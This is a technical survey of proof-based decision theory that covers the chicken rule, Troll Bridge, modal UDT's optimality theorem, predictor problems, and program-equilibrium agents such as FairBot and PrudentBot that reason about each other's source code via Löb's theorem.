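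The programmer has to know L, or an upper bound on it, in advance. A commenter pointed out that the search limit is part of the agent's code, so raising it could lengthen the proofs and raise L. Nesov agreed that this could happen in general, but not in Newcomb's problem, where the two proofs do not depend on the agent's code.

### Why other search orders can fail

Benson-Tilsen's agent from the five-and-ten problem has no separate chicken rule. It searches a list of utilities for each action, and Benson-Tilsen shows that it always records either the action's true utility or the first number on the list. If the first number is not the true utility, the agent records it only if PA proves that the agent does not take the action.

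Suppose every list starts with a symbol ∞ that counts as larger than any number. If PA proved that the agent does not take some action, the agent would record ∞ for it and then take an action with ∞ recorded. But PA would then have proved that this action yields ∞, when it yields an ordinary number. A sound theory cannot prove this, so the agent records only true utilities and takes the best action. This has the same effect as the chicken rule. If there is a highest possible utility, putting that first works too.

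Someone who knows only which actions and utilities are possible cannot guarantee the best action with any other choice of first entries. Suppose the list for action a starts with 7, the list for action b starts with 9, and in fact a yields 100 and b yields 8. If PA proved that the agent does not take a, the agent would record 7 for a and either 8 or 9 for b, so it would take b. PA proves this implication, so by Löb's theorem it also proves that the agent does not take a. The agent therefore takes b and receives 8 instead of 100. The same can happen whenever the lowest first entry is below some possible utility, because an action the agent does not take might yield that utility.

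This result compares search orders within one class of agents and does not exclude every other design. It also makes three assumptions:

- The universe is transparent, meaning that if an action would really lead to a certain utility, PA proves the corresponding conditional.
- The universe is behavioural, meaning that any two agents that take the same action receive the same utility.
- The agent has a provability oracle.

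Slepnev's argument also depends on the universe, and he notes that it is easy to write one in which his agent gives up at step 2. He hoped that the universes in which it succeeds would roughly match the "fair" decision problems, where only the agent's action affects its utility, but had no strong argument that they do. A universe that rewards agents for having particular source code can penalise any decision theory, so he does not consider it a good test.

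### The costs of the rule

Benson-Tilsen calls the rule unappealing because the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether the agent would keep the rule if it could rewrite its code. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies the general question of when agents preserve their own properties over time. The rule also does not carry over neatly to agents that reason with probabilities, where the corresponding difficulty concerns actions with probability zero.

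The rule also affects how the agent evaluates the actions it rejects. A *model* of PA is a structure in which all of PA's axioms are true. The ordinary natural numbers form one model, but others also contain infinitely large "numbers". In some of these models, such a number counts as the code of a proof that does not really exist. PA proves a sentence exactly when the sentence is true in every model. So PA proves "A() = a → U() = u" exactly when U() returns u in every model in which the agent takes a.

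In Newcomb's problem, the agent takes both boxes only in models that contain one of these unreal proofs, in this case a proof that it does not take both boxes. Step 1 then makes it take them. Its estimate of what would happen if it took both boxes therefore comes entirely from models where the chicken rule makes it do so. This does no harm here, because the agent gets 1,000 for taking both boxes in those models too.

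Even the order of checking in step 1 can matter. Suppose two agents in a Prisoner's Dilemma have the same code, except that one checks defection first and the other checks cooperation first. In models where PA is inconsistent, the first agent defects and the second cooperates, so neither can prove that they will act alike. The agent that checks defection first gives up at step 2, whereas two exact copies would have cooperated.

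### A payoff that depends on what PA proves

Benja Fallenstein described a problem in which the models supplied by the chicken rule lead the agent to the wrong action. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* mentions that Fallenstein also offered a counterexample to the conjecture about proof length. In Fallenstein's problem, action 2 always pays 5. Action 1 pays 10 unless PA proves that the agent does not take it, in which case it pays 0:

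- U() = 10 ↔ A() = 1 and ¬□(A() ≠ 1)
- U() = 5 ↔ A() = 2
- U() = 0 ↔ A() = 1 and □(A() ≠ 1)

Action 1 is better, but an agent with the chicken rule takes action 2. Any program that returns 1 receives 10, because a sound theory does not prove that the program returns something else.

Let C be the sentence "A() = 1 → □(A() ≠ 1)", which states that the agent takes action 1 only if PA proves that it does not. To apply Löb's theorem, we need PA to prove □C → C. The argument inside PA assumes □C and A() = 1:

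1. □(A() = 1 → U() = 0), from □C and the payoffs.
2. □(A() = 2 → U() = 5), from the payoffs.
3. The agent does not give up, because step 2 of its algorithm can find a utility for both actions. It therefore returned action 1 in either step 1 or step 3.
4. If it returned action 1 in step 3, PA had not ruled out either action, since otherwise the agent would have stopped at step 1. It therefore recorded only 0 for action 1 and 5 for action 2, because a second utility for either action would have ruled that action out. But with 0 and 5 it would have returned action 2, which contradicts A() = 1.
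5. So it returned action 1 in step 1, which happens only if □(A() ≠ 1).

PA therefore proves □C → C, and by Löb's theorem it proves C, so PA proves "A() = 1 → U() = 0". Since PA is sound, step 1 does not return an action. The agent then compares 0 with 5 and takes action 2.

The certificate "A() = 2 → U() = 5" is correct, and the agent receives the certified 5. The agent's conditional about action 1 is also true, but only because the agent does not take action 1. The payoff depends only on the action, so the universe is behavioural in Benson-Tilsen's sense. It is not transparent, because PA cannot prove that action 1 leads to 10.

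A threshold agent that requires at least 5 can use the same certificate to take action 2 without proving anything about action 1. A threshold agent that requires at least 10 finds no certificate, so it receives 10 only if its default is action 1. An agent with the chicken rule and a stronger theory, such as PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, can solve this version of the problem, but it fails in a version where the payoff depends on what the stronger theory proves.

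### Troll Bridge

The best-known example of this pattern is Demski's *Troll Bridge* (2019), which credits the results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", such as faulty logic. The agent gets 10 for crossing safely, −10 if it is on the bridge when it explodes, and 0 for not crossing. In the purely logical version, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. The story was written to explain Eisenstat's earlier example in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, where one action yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 otherwise.

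The agent takes the action with the highest utility it can prove, and stays put by default. It has no separate chicken rule, but the way it chooses actions has the same effect. If it proved that it does not cross, it could also prove that crossing yields 10, and it would then cross.

Let B be the sentence "if the agent crosses, U() = −10". Inside PA, assume □B and that the agent crosses:

1. The agent crosses only if PA proves that crossing yields 10 or 0.
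2. PA also proves that crossing yields −10, by □B, so it proves that the agent does not cross.
3. PA therefore proves "if the agent crosses, U() = 10", because the antecedent is refutable. PA can verify that this proof exists and that the agent crosses when it finds it, so PA also proves that the agent crosses.
4. PA is inconsistent, from 2 and 3. The troll blows up the bridge, and U() = −10.

So PA proves □B → B, and by Löb's theorem it proves B. The agent can also prove that staying put yields 0, so it does not cross. The third step fills a gap that commenters found in the original post. Another commenter objected that the post applied Löb's theorem under the assumption that the agent crosses, which is not valid in general. The argument above avoids this because B includes that assumption.

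The agent correctly certified that staying put yields 0, and it receives 0. Demski does not fault that decision in the purely logical version, because a proof-based agent cannot prove that PA is consistent and so cannot prove that the bridge is safe. He objects that the agent is certain the bridge would explode when it should be uncertain, and that it reasons as if crossing could make PA inconsistent.

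One commenter thought the reasoning was sane, because an agent that crosses must have proved that crossing is a good idea. It has therefore proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent theory can do. Demski answered with the example of a chess player who sees that moving the queen into danger forces checkmate in four moves. The player then reasons that only poor players put their queen in danger, that a poor player would bungle the checkmate, and that the move is therefore bad. The player rejects the move because of what it would suggest about their skill, when they should judge it by its consequences.

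Another commenter distinguished between predicting the agent and deciding as the agent. Someone who knows its code and sees it start to cross should infer that PA is inconsistent and expect an explosion. The agent, while deciding, should consider only what its crossing would cause. This distinction seems the most useful one, because we can accept the proof of B and still deny that the agent should base its decision on B. But it requires an account of what a logical fact causes, which nobody in the discussion supplied.

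Demski compares the case to the Smoking Lesion, a puzzle in which a lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke, while smoking is harmless. An agent that treats its own actions as evidence refuses to smoke, because smoking would suggest it has the lesion. A proof-based agent also adds an action to what it knows and derives what follows, so it treats crossing as evidence that its logic is faulty.

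The proof fails for an agent whose default is to cross, so Demski changes the troll to also blow up the bridge when the agent crosses by default. The agent then no longer reasons as if it controlled PA, but it still concludes from a circular argument that the bridge would explode.

Demski came to think the mistake was clearer in agents that weigh probabilities. We would expect such an agent to cross if it thought its logic was probably consistent. In his version, the agent refuses even when the explosion would lose it only 0.000001 utility and a safe crossing would gain it 10, because a similar use of Löb's theorem makes it certain that crossing would lead to the explosion.

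All of these examples use some form of the chicken rule, which Demski describes as a catch-22. Without the rule, agents are vulnerable to the spurious proofs of the five-and-ten problem. He considers these much more common than problems like Troll Bridge. He leaves open whether a full account of logical counterfactuals could replace the rule, or whether Troll Bridge is too hard and agents will remain vulnerable to it.

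## An agent that tries to prove the best outcome first

An agent can get the effect of the chicken rule from the order of its proof searches alone. Benson-Tilsen's agent does so when every action's list starts with the highest possible utility. A simpler design uses one list for all the actions together. It looks for an action that provably leads to the best outcome, then for one that provably leads to the next best, and acts on the first proof it finds:

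```
A():
    for each utility u, from highest to lowest:
        for each action a, in a fixed order:
            if PA proves "A() = a → U() = u", return a
    return the default action
```

This agent is known as modal UDT because Slepnev formulated it in provability logic, a modal logic whose one special symbol is □. The agent has a provability oracle.

A proof that an action yields exactly u also proves that it yields at least u, so in each search the agent is looking for a threshold certificate. It starts with the highest threshold and lowers it only when it finds no proof for any action. Unlike the agent in the five-and-ten problem, it never compares one action's utility with another's. If PA is sound, the agent receives the utility it proved for the action it takes.

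This search order replaces the chicken rule. If PA proves that the agent does not take some action, it also proves that if the agent takes that action, it gets the highest utility on the list. Some search at the top of the list therefore succeeds, and since PA is sound, the agent gets that utility.

### Five and ten in both orders

In the five-and-ten problem the agent takes the $10 whichever bill it checks first, but the order affects what it can prove about itself.

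Suppose the agent checks the ten first. The first search succeeds, so PA can prove A() = 10. As with the threshold agent that checked the ten first, PA then also proves harmless spurious conditionals about the five, such as "A() = 5 → U() = 10". Slepnev originally wrote that his design made spurious conditionals unprovable, but changed the wording after a commenter found this case.

If the agent checks the five first, its search for a proof of "A() = 5 → U() = 10" fails, as it did for the threshold agent that required at least 10. The agent then checks the ten and takes it. This time PA cannot prove A() = 10, because it would have to prove that the first search fails.

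| | Ten checked first | Five checked first |
|---|---|---|
| Searches before the agent acts | 1 | 2 |
| Action taken | ten | ten |
| Does PA prove A() = 10? | yes | only on the assumption that PA is consistent |
| Does PA prove "A() = 5 → U() = 10"? | yes | no |

The order no longer matters if the list also contains a utility that neither bill gives, such as 20. If PA could rule out either bill, a search for 20 would succeed and the agent would have to receive 20, which is impossible. So PA cannot prove which bill the agent will take in either order.

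Provability logic turns this kind of reasoning into a calculation. *From halting oracles to modal logic* explains how to replace an agent's code with an equation. Let F be the sentence "the agent takes the five", and suppose that the agent checks the five first. It takes the five exactly when PA proves "F → U() = 10". Since U() = 10 holds exactly when F is false, this conditional amounts to "not F", and the equation is

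*F ↔ □(not F).*

*A primer on provability logic* gives the facts needed to solve the equation. If the unknown sentence appears on the right only inside boxes, a solution always exists, and a computer program can find it. Any two solutions are provably equivalent. Here the solution is □⊥, so the agent takes the five exactly when PA is inconsistent. If the agent checks the ten first and T is the sentence "the agent takes the ten", the equation is T ↔ □(T → T). The right-hand side is provable, so T is true.

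### A reward that depends on whether PA is consistent

Some payoffs are too hard for PA to certify at all. Consider a universe with these rules:

- Action 1 pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 otherwise.
- Action 2 pays 0 if PA is consistent and 10 otherwise.

PA is consistent, so action 1 is the better choice. Suppose the agent searches only for proofs of 10, since a guarantee of at least 0 is worth nothing here. Both searches fail:

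1. If PA proved "A() = 1 → U() = 10", the agent's first search would succeed and it would return 1. PA could verify this, so it would prove U() = 10 and therefore its own consistency. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules this out.
2. If PA proved "A() = 2 → U() = 10", the agent would return 2 and, since PA is sound, receive 10. But action 2 really pays 0.

The agent falls back on its default action and gets 10 or 0, depending on which default its programmer chose. Lowering the threshold from 10 to 1 does not help, because both require the same proof. The agent cannot certify any useful threshold, unlike in the five-and-ten problem, where a threshold certificate was easy to find even when comparing the actions caused problems.

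The agent does no better if it continues the search down to 0. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, so the agent's first search would succeed and it would take action 1. PA can carry out this argument, so it proves that the agent takes action 2 only if PA is consistent. That gives a proof of "A() = 2 → U() = 0". No earlier search succeeds, so the agent acts on this proof, takes action 2 and receives a utility of 0, as proved. The basic guarantee holds, but the agent takes the wrong action even if its default was the right one.

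Searching for lower bounds instead of exact values can lead the agent to a better action. Suppose the payoffs are changed so that action 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent and 8 if it is not, while action 2 always yields 5. An agent that looks for exact values cannot prove that action 1 yields 10, because this again requires a proof of consistency. It cannot prove that action 1 yields 8 either, since it would act on the proof and receive 10. It therefore takes action 2, for which it can prove an exact value, and gets 5. An agent that searches for proofs of "U() ≥ u" finds from the code that action 1 yields at least 8, takes it and receives 10. One commenter on Slepnev's post suggested a similar change for uncertain outcomes, with the agent looking for lower bounds on expected utility.

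### The optimality theorem

Another remedy is to give the agent a stronger theory. If the agent searches for proofs in PA plus the axiom "PA is consistent", it immediately proves that action 1 yields 10 in each of these universes. The same axiom solves the problem in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, where the agent settled for 5.

Fallenstein proved in 2014 that some true axiom is always enough for a large class of problems. A decision problem is *extensional* if any two agents that take the same action get the same outcome, a property Benson-Tilsen calls behavioural. It is *provably* extensional if PA proves that it is extensional. A universe that only runs A() and uses the result is provably extensional, but one whose outcome depends on what PA can prove about A() may not be. Fallenstein's problem from the previous section is extensional,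 but PA cannot prove that it is.

The theorem covers problems that we can write in provability logic:

*For every provably extensional problem there is a true sentence φ such that modal UDT, searching for proofs in PA + φ, gets the best outcome that any agent can get on that problem.*

Here PA + φ is PA with φ as an extra axiom. Fallenstein, Soares and the philosopher Kenny Easwaran had earlier proved a version for agents with bounded proof searches.

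The simplest choice of φ is a complete payoff table. For five-and-ten, the table is "a program that returns 5 gets 5, and a program that returns 10 gets 10". Let u* be the highest payoff in the table and a* the first action in the agent's order that has this payoff.

One half of the proof shows that the agent will find a certificate for u*. The reasoning takes place inside PA + φ:

1. Suppose A() = a*.
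2. The agent then takes the same action as a program that does nothing but return a*.
3. The problem is extensional, so the agent gets the same outcome as that program.
4. By φ, that program gets u*.
5. So A() = a* → U() = u*.

The agent's search therefore stops at u* and a* if it has not stopped before.

The other half of the proof shows that the agent does not stop earlier with something worse. We argue outside PA and assume that PA is sound. Suppose the agent stops earlier, on a proof of "A() = b → U() = v". Because it searches from the highest utility down, v is at least u*. The agent takes b, and since φ is true and PA is sound, it receives v. No action yields more than u*, so v equals u*. But then b is an earlier action with the highest utility, which contradicts the choice of a* as the first such action. The agent therefore stops at a* and receives u*.

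The agent can carry out the first half, proving that no program gets more than u*, because it knows the whole table. It generally can't carry out the second half, proving that it will itself get u*, because it would usually have to show that all its earlier searches fail, which requires the consistency of PA + φ. This is also why PA could not prove what the agent that checks the five first would do.

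### A weaker axiom that is enough

A theorem that lets us write the payoffs into the agent's axioms may seem too generous, since finding out the payoffs is often the hard part of a decision. Fallenstein's follow-up, *Improving the modal UDT optimality result*, assumes less and, following a commenter's suggestion, compares modal UDT with a particular rival. If modal UDT's theory is sound and proves that the rival takes action a and gets outcome u, then modal UDT gets at least u on the same provably extensional problem.

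The theory proves that an agent taking action a gets u, because the rival gets u by taking a. Modal UDT's search will therefore stop at u unless it has already found a proof of something better. In effect, the rival's score is a minimum, and the agent does not need to know the other payoffs or whether the rival has chosen well.

In discussing these results, LaVictoire credits Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff with a further simplification. The axiom can be a strong enough statement about consistency, with no mention of the problem or the rival. Adding such statements to PA gives a sequence of increasingly strong theories. PA+1 is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, PA+2 is PA+1 plus the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. In the notation of provability logic, PA+n is PA with the extra axiom ¬□ⁿ⊥, where □ⁿ stands for n boxes in a row.

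The simplification depends on the fact that every sentence built only from ⊥, □ and the ordinary connectives is provably equivalent to some combination, using "and", "or" and "not", of the sentences ⊥, □⊥, □□⊥ and so on. If the longest of these in the combination is □ⁿ⊥, then PA+n refutes it. PA+n also refutes all the shorter ones, because PA proves that each sentence in the list implies the next. PA+n therefore proves or refutes the whole combination.

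The entries in the payoff table are sentences of this kind. So for any provably extensional problem written in provability logic, PA+n proves the whole table once n is large enough, and the agent takes the best action. The result also appears to hold for agents that use an explicit chicken rule. The programmer still has to choose n, and the right n depends on the problem.

### Problems that punish one particular agent

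No choice of n works for every problem. The LessWrong user drnickbone described how to build a fair problem on which any given agent does badly, and Fallenstein formalized the argument in provability logic. Any agent facing the problem gets 5 if it takes the same action the given agent would take on this problem, and 10 if it takes a different one.

This "evil" problem is provably extensional, because all agents that take the same action get the same payoff. The agent it was built for gets 5, while a trivial program that always takes the other action gets 10. So no single agent can be best on all fair problems.

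When modal UDT using PA faces its own evil problem with two actions, PA proves U() = 5 outright, because the agent trivially does what it does. If PA also proved that one of the actions yields 10, it could prove that the agent does not take that action. But the agent would take any action proved to yield 10, so PA, being sound, contains no such proof. The agent's searches for a proof that an action yields 10 therefore fail, its search for a proof of "A() = 1 → U() = 5" succeeds, and it takes action 1.

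Modal UDT with PA+2 does better on the same problem. To prove that the weaker agent takes action 1, it has to prove that both searches for 10 fail. The consistency of PA is enough to show that the search about action 1 fails, and the consistency of PA+1 is enough for the search about action 2. The stronger agent can therefore prove that action 2 yields 10, so it takes action 2. However, it has an evil problem of its own, which would require a still stronger agent.

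A commenter doubted that these problems reveal a defect in the losing agent, because a rival that wins by working out what the loser does has to think for longer, and an agent with more time unsurprisingly does better. The loser could do just as well if someone told it what the rival had worked out.

Fallenstein raised a different doubt, about what we mean by "could have done better". The optimality theorem is about what would happen if we replaced the agent with another program. The agent fails its evil problem on that test, because the other program gets 10. But we could also ask what would have happened if the same agent had chosen differently. Its copy inside the problem would have chosen differently too, and the payoff would still have been 5. Fallenstein thinks that we really care about the second question, and that the first is easier to analyse.

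Fallenstein made the harder question precise by proposing that an action a leads to outcome u if PA proves "A() = a → U() = u" and does not prove A() ≠ a. The second condition excludes conditionals that PA proves only because it can prove that the agent doesn't take the action. In the evil problem, both actions lead to 5 by this definition, so the agent has made no mistake. More generally, whenever every action leads to some outcome, modal UDT takes an action that leads to the best of those outcomes.

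The definition doesn't always give a sensible answer. In the problem where action 1 yields 10 unless PA proves that the agent does not take it, modal UDT takes action 2 and gets 5. PA proves that action 1 would yield 0 and does not prove that the agent won't take it, so by this definition action 1 leads to 0 and the agent has chosen correctly. Fallenstein considers this worse than a case where PA can't prove what an action would yield. Here the definition gives a definite answer for every action, with no sign that one of them is wrong.

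### Problems that predict the agent by proof

The optimality theorem also requires that the universe depend on the agent only by running it. Many of the problems that motivated updateless decision theory involve a predictor, which might reason about the agent instead of running it.

LaVictoire gave a pair of very simple universes in which this makes a difference. Universe X pays if PA proves that the agent takes action 1. Universe Y pays if PA proves that the agent takes action 2. A program that always returns 1 wins in X, and one that always returns 2 wins in Y. No agent that learns about its universe only by asking what PA can prove wins in both:

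1. If PA were inconsistent, the answer to every question about provability would be yes. The agent would get the same answers in X as in Y, and so would take the same action.
2. PA can prove line 1.
3. Suppose the agent wins in both universes. Then PA proves that it takes action 1 in X and action 2 in Y, so PA proves that the two actions differ.
4. From 2 and 3, PA proves its own consistency, which is impossible.

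An agent could easily take the right action in each universe, but PA also has to be able to prove that it does.

An agent can win in both universes if the predictor uses the stronger axioms of PA+100. The agent does one thing when a proof search succeeds and another when it fails, which works because PA+100 can prove that certain searches in PA fail. A commenter conjectured that, with N actions and one such universe for each, an agent can win in all of them exactly when the predictor uses at least PA+(N−1).

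An improved, "escalating" version of modal UDT uses a stronger theory for each new search. Later searches can then take account of earlier failures, which ordinary modal UDT cannot do. LaVictoire also made a conjecture about how this version would behave in simple universes where the payoff depends on the agent's action and on what a predictor proves about it. If the predictor's theory is stronger than any the agent uses, the predictor should be right about the agent, and the agent should take the best action given that the predictor is right.

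*PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* refutes both parts. Its counterexample to the claim about the predictor is a universe where action 2 yields a utility of 5. Action 1 yields 10 if PA+100 proves that the agent takes action 2, and 0 otherwise.

The agent first looks for a proof that action 1 yields a utility of 10. If it found one, it would take action 1 and actually receive 10, so PA+100 would have proved the false statement that the agent takes action 2. The search therefore fails. The agent then proves that action 2 yields 5 and takes that action.

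PA+100 cannot prove that the agent takes action 2, even though the agent makes only a handful of searches. If PA+100 were inconsistent, it would prove everything, including that the agent takes action 2. PA could then prove that this proof exists, and therefore that action 1 gives utility 10, so the agent would take action 1. To prove that the agent takes action 2, PA+100 would therefore have to prove its own consistency. The extra axioms do not help, because the utility depends on what PA+100 can prove.

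Swapping the 10 and the 0 gives a counterexample to the claim about the agent. Action 1 now pays 10 unless PA+100 proves that the agent takes action 2. To certify the 10, the agent would have to prove that PA+100 has no such proof, and PA cannot prove this. The agent therefore takes action 2 and gets 5, while a program that always takes action 1 gets 10.

In one version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor fills the big box only if PA proves that the agent takes that box alone. If modal UDT uses PA and considers taking the single box first, all its proof searches fail and it takes its default action. Fallenstein and Soares found this in 2015 with a program that computes what modal UDT does. They had already reached a different answer on a whiteboard, and the program's result led them to find a mistake in their proof.

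The agent doesn't get the million, whichever action is its default. Suppose the default is to take the single box. If PA could prove that the agent takes the single box, it could also prove any statement of the form "if the agent takes both boxes, then ...". One of the agent's searches would then have succeeded, and it would not have reached its default. So PA has no such proof, the big box is empty, and the agent gets nothing. If the default is to take both boxes, the agent gets 1,000. A program that simply takes the single box gets 1,000,000, because PA can prove what it does by tracing its execution.

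Whether an agent benefits from a predictor depends on what each can work out about the other. *agent simulates predictor using second level oracles*, which credits the idea to the researcher Jessica Taylor, distinguishes the advantage of stronger axioms, such as those of ZFC, from the advantage of greater computing power. The post represents greater computing power by a system that adds to PA every true statement of the form "no number has such-and-such a property", where a computer can check the property for any given number. The consistency of PA is one of these statements, since PA is consistent exactly when no number codes a proof of a contradiction in PA.

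Suppose the agent reasons in ZFC and the predictor has more computing power. The agent can't work out the prediction in advance, but ZFC can prove that the predictor always foresees the agent's action correctly. The agent first tries to prove that it can get 1,001,000, the payoff for taking both boxes when the big one is full, and fails. It then proves that taking only the big box yields 1,000,000, so it takes only that box.

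If we swap their positions, the agent has enough computing power to determine whether the predictor finds a proof, so it knows what is in the big box before it chooses. Taking both boxes yields 1,000 more whatever the big box contains, so the best outcome the agent can prove comes from taking both. The predictor can prove in ZFC that the agent will reason this way, so it leaves the big box empty, and the agent takes both boxes and receives 1,000.

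## Agents that cooperate when they can prove cooperation

In Newcomb's problem, one program chooses and another only predicts. When two programs play a game and each can read the other's source code, both of them predict and both choose. The usual example is the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, with the same payoffs as for the two identical agents earlier:

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
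|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 |

As before, defecting yields 1 more unit of utility if we hold the opponent's action fixed. But an opponent that reads code may cooperate only with programs that cooperate back.

The simplest such program, CliqueBot, cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that a program like this defects against a version of itself with one extra comment in the code.

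### FairBot

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied a program that responds to what its opponent does, however its code is written:

```
FairBot(X):
    if PA proves "X cooperates with FairBot", cooperate
    otherwise, defect
```

When two FairBots meet, each cooperates only if it can prove that the other does. This looks like a regress that never gets started, but Löb's theorem shows that they cooperate. Let A be the sentence "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B the sentence "the second cooperates with the first". PA proves each of these lines:

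1. □B → A and □A → B, from the code of the two programs.
2. □(A and B) → (□A and □B), because a proof of both sentences gives a proof of each.
3. □(A and B) → (A and B), from 1 and 2.
4. A and B, from 3 by Löb's theorem.

Barasz and colleagues credit Slepnev with the first proof that two FairBots cooperate with each other. The proof relies only on the rule each program follows, so it works even if the two programs are written in different languages. The same argument doesn't prove mutual defection, because FairBot defects when it lacks a proof of cooperation, not when it finds a proof of defection.

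FairBot is also *unexploitable*, which means that it never cooperates with a program that defects against it:

1. FairBot cooperates only if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with it.
2. PA is sound, so the opponent does cooperate, and FairBot gets 2.
3. In every other case FairBot defects and gets 3 or 1.

FairBot gets at least 1 against every opponent. The proof it looks for is in effect a threshold certificate, since it shows that cooperating will yield 2. If FairBot finds no such proof, it defects by default, which always yields at least 1. The threshold agents in earlier sections had no such guarantee when they fell back on their defaults.

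FairBot's guarantee also limits what its opponents can get. An opponent gets 3 only by defecting while FairBot cooperates, which the guarantee rules out, so no program gets more than 2 against FairBot. FairBot gets 2 against itself, so neither player can gain by submitting a different program. Here we can prove that a choice is optimal because the opponent's guarantee puts an upper bound on the player's payoff.

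FairBot does less well against CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates. PA easily proves that CooperateBot cooperates, so FairBot cooperates and gets 2, although defecting would have given it 3.

### PrudentBot

Barasz and colleagues defend the objection that FairBot should not cooperate with CooperateBot. In their example, someone has a cold and is deciding whether to go out and infect other people. The virus could mutate and put the person in hospital, but it almost certainly won't. The person is formally in a Prisoner's Dilemma with an opponent that always cooperates, yet nobody feels obliged to cooperate in return by spreading the virus. Many things in the world could count as a CooperateBot in this way.

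PrudentBot adds a second test, which uses DefectBot, a program that always defects:

```
PrudentBot(X):
    if PA proves "X cooperates with PrudentBot"
    and PA+1 proves "X defects against DefectBot", cooperate
    otherwise, defect
```

CooperateBot fails the second test because it cooperates with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against it and gets a payoff of 3. Like FairBot, PrudentBot is unexploitable because it cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates.

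The second test uses PA+1 because FairBot defects against DefectBot only when its proof search fails, and PA cannot prove that the search fails. PA+1 can, because it adds the assumption that PA is consistent. PA proves that DefectBot defects, so if PA is consistent, it cannot also prove that DefectBot cooperates. FairBot therefore passes the second test, and PA can verify that it does. PrudentBot and FairBot then each cooperate if PA proves that the other does, so they cooperate by the same argument as two FairBots. Two PrudentBots cooperate for the same reason. If both tests used PA, PrudentBot could not cooperate with itself.

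The reference to DefectBot is essential. FairBot and PrudentBot are *modal agents*, which act only on what is provable about the opponent's behaviour towards them and towards a fixed list of simpler modal agents. Barasz and colleagues prove that if a modal agent X considers only the opponent's behaviour towards X, and PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot, then X also cooperates with CooperateBot. This is because PA then also proves that FairBot cooperates with X, so X's test gives the same result for FairBot as for CooperateBot.

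### Opponents that reward the wrong thing

PrudentBot improves on FairBot, but no program gets the best possible result against every opponent. For any program X, someone can write an opponent that defects against X and cooperates with every other program, much like the evil problems for modal UDT. This opponent has to recognise X's source code, which modal agents cannot do because they respond only to behaviour. Some program might therefore be best when all the opponents are modal agents, but Barasz and colleagues describe several obstacles to this.

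One is TrollBot, which cooperates with X if PA proves that X cooperates with DefectBot, and otherwise defects. PrudentBot defects against DefectBot, so PA, being sound, has no proof that it cooperates. TrollBot therefore defects against PrudentBot. PrudentBot finds no proof that TrollBot cooperates, so it defects too and gets 1. CooperateBot does cooperate with DefectBot, so TrollBot cooperates with it and CooperateBot gets 2. The table gives the payoff to the program on the left:

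| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot | TrollBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| DefectBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

No program can do as well as possible against both TrollBot and DefectBot. To get more than 1 from TrollBot, a program must provably cooperate with DefectBot, and then it gets 0 from DefectBot instead of 1. More generally, if two modal agents behave differently towards some modal agent, there is another modal agent that cooperates with the first and defects against the second.

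JustBot creates a different difficulty. It cooperates with X if PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. A program can exploit it by recognising FairBot's source code, cooperating with FairBot and defecting against everyone else. But JustBot and FairBot make the same move against any given opponent, so no modal agent can tell them apart or exploit JustBot. A standard of optimality based only on play against modal agents would therefore rank JustBot level with FairBot, even though JustBot can be exploited and FairBot cannot.

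Modal agents can also fail to reach mutual cooperation with opponents that are harder to predict. For each number K, there is a WaitFairBot that cooperates with X if PA+K is consistent and proves that X cooperates with WaitFairBot. The consistency condition is true, so it never changes what WaitFairBot does. But any proof that WaitFairBot cooperates must also prove that PA+K is consistent, which PA cannot do. PrudentBot therefore defects, and so does WaitFairBot. A FairBot that searched for proofs in PA+(K+1) would cooperate with this WaitFairBot, but not with the one for K+1. Any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot once K is large enough.

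PrudentBot's rule for when to cooperate guarantees it a fixed minimum payoff of 1 against each of these opponents. To be the best reply to an opponent, PrudentBot would also have to do at least as well as every other program does against that opponent, and the opponent can treat other programs better. For example, TrollBot can reward CooperateBot for cooperating with DefectBot, but it cannot get PrudentBot to cooperate while TrollBot defects.

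Barasz and colleagues think PrudentBot may be good enough in practice, because programs like TrollBot and JustBot are unlikely to arise naturally. They leave open whether anyone can turn this judgement into a useful definition of optimality.

### Proofs of limited length

All of these programs use an oracle. Critch replaced it with a search through proofs of at most k characters. FairBot_k cooperates if it finds such a proof that the opponent cooperates, and otherwise defects.

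Two copies of FairBot_k cooperate with each other once k is large enough. It is easy to conclude instead that they will search until they reach the limit and then defect. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two copies would do, and none of them got it right at first. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) reports that about 95% of roughly 100 graduate students and faculty in computer science predicted defection.

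This follows from a bounded version of Löb's theorem. Let p(k) be a statement about the number k, and let f(k) be a limit on proof length that grows fast enough with k:

*If the theory proves, for every k, that p(k) holds whenever p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then it proves p(k) for every k above some threshold.*

For FairBot_k, p(k) is "two copies of FairBot_k cooperate", and f(k) is k. The condition holds because a proof of p(k) within the limit would make both copies cooperate.

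The proof of the theorem follows Löb's original proof, but also keeps track of how long each step is. It relies on these facts about the theory:

- It can express any computable function, as PA can.
- It can write the number k with about log k symbols. In binary, for example, a million takes only 20 digits.
- It allows abbreviations, so that a long formula does not have to be written out repeatedly.
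- If a statement has a proof of n characters, the theory can prove that fact with a proof of at most E(n) characters. Critch expects E(n) to be roughly proportional to n in practical systems.

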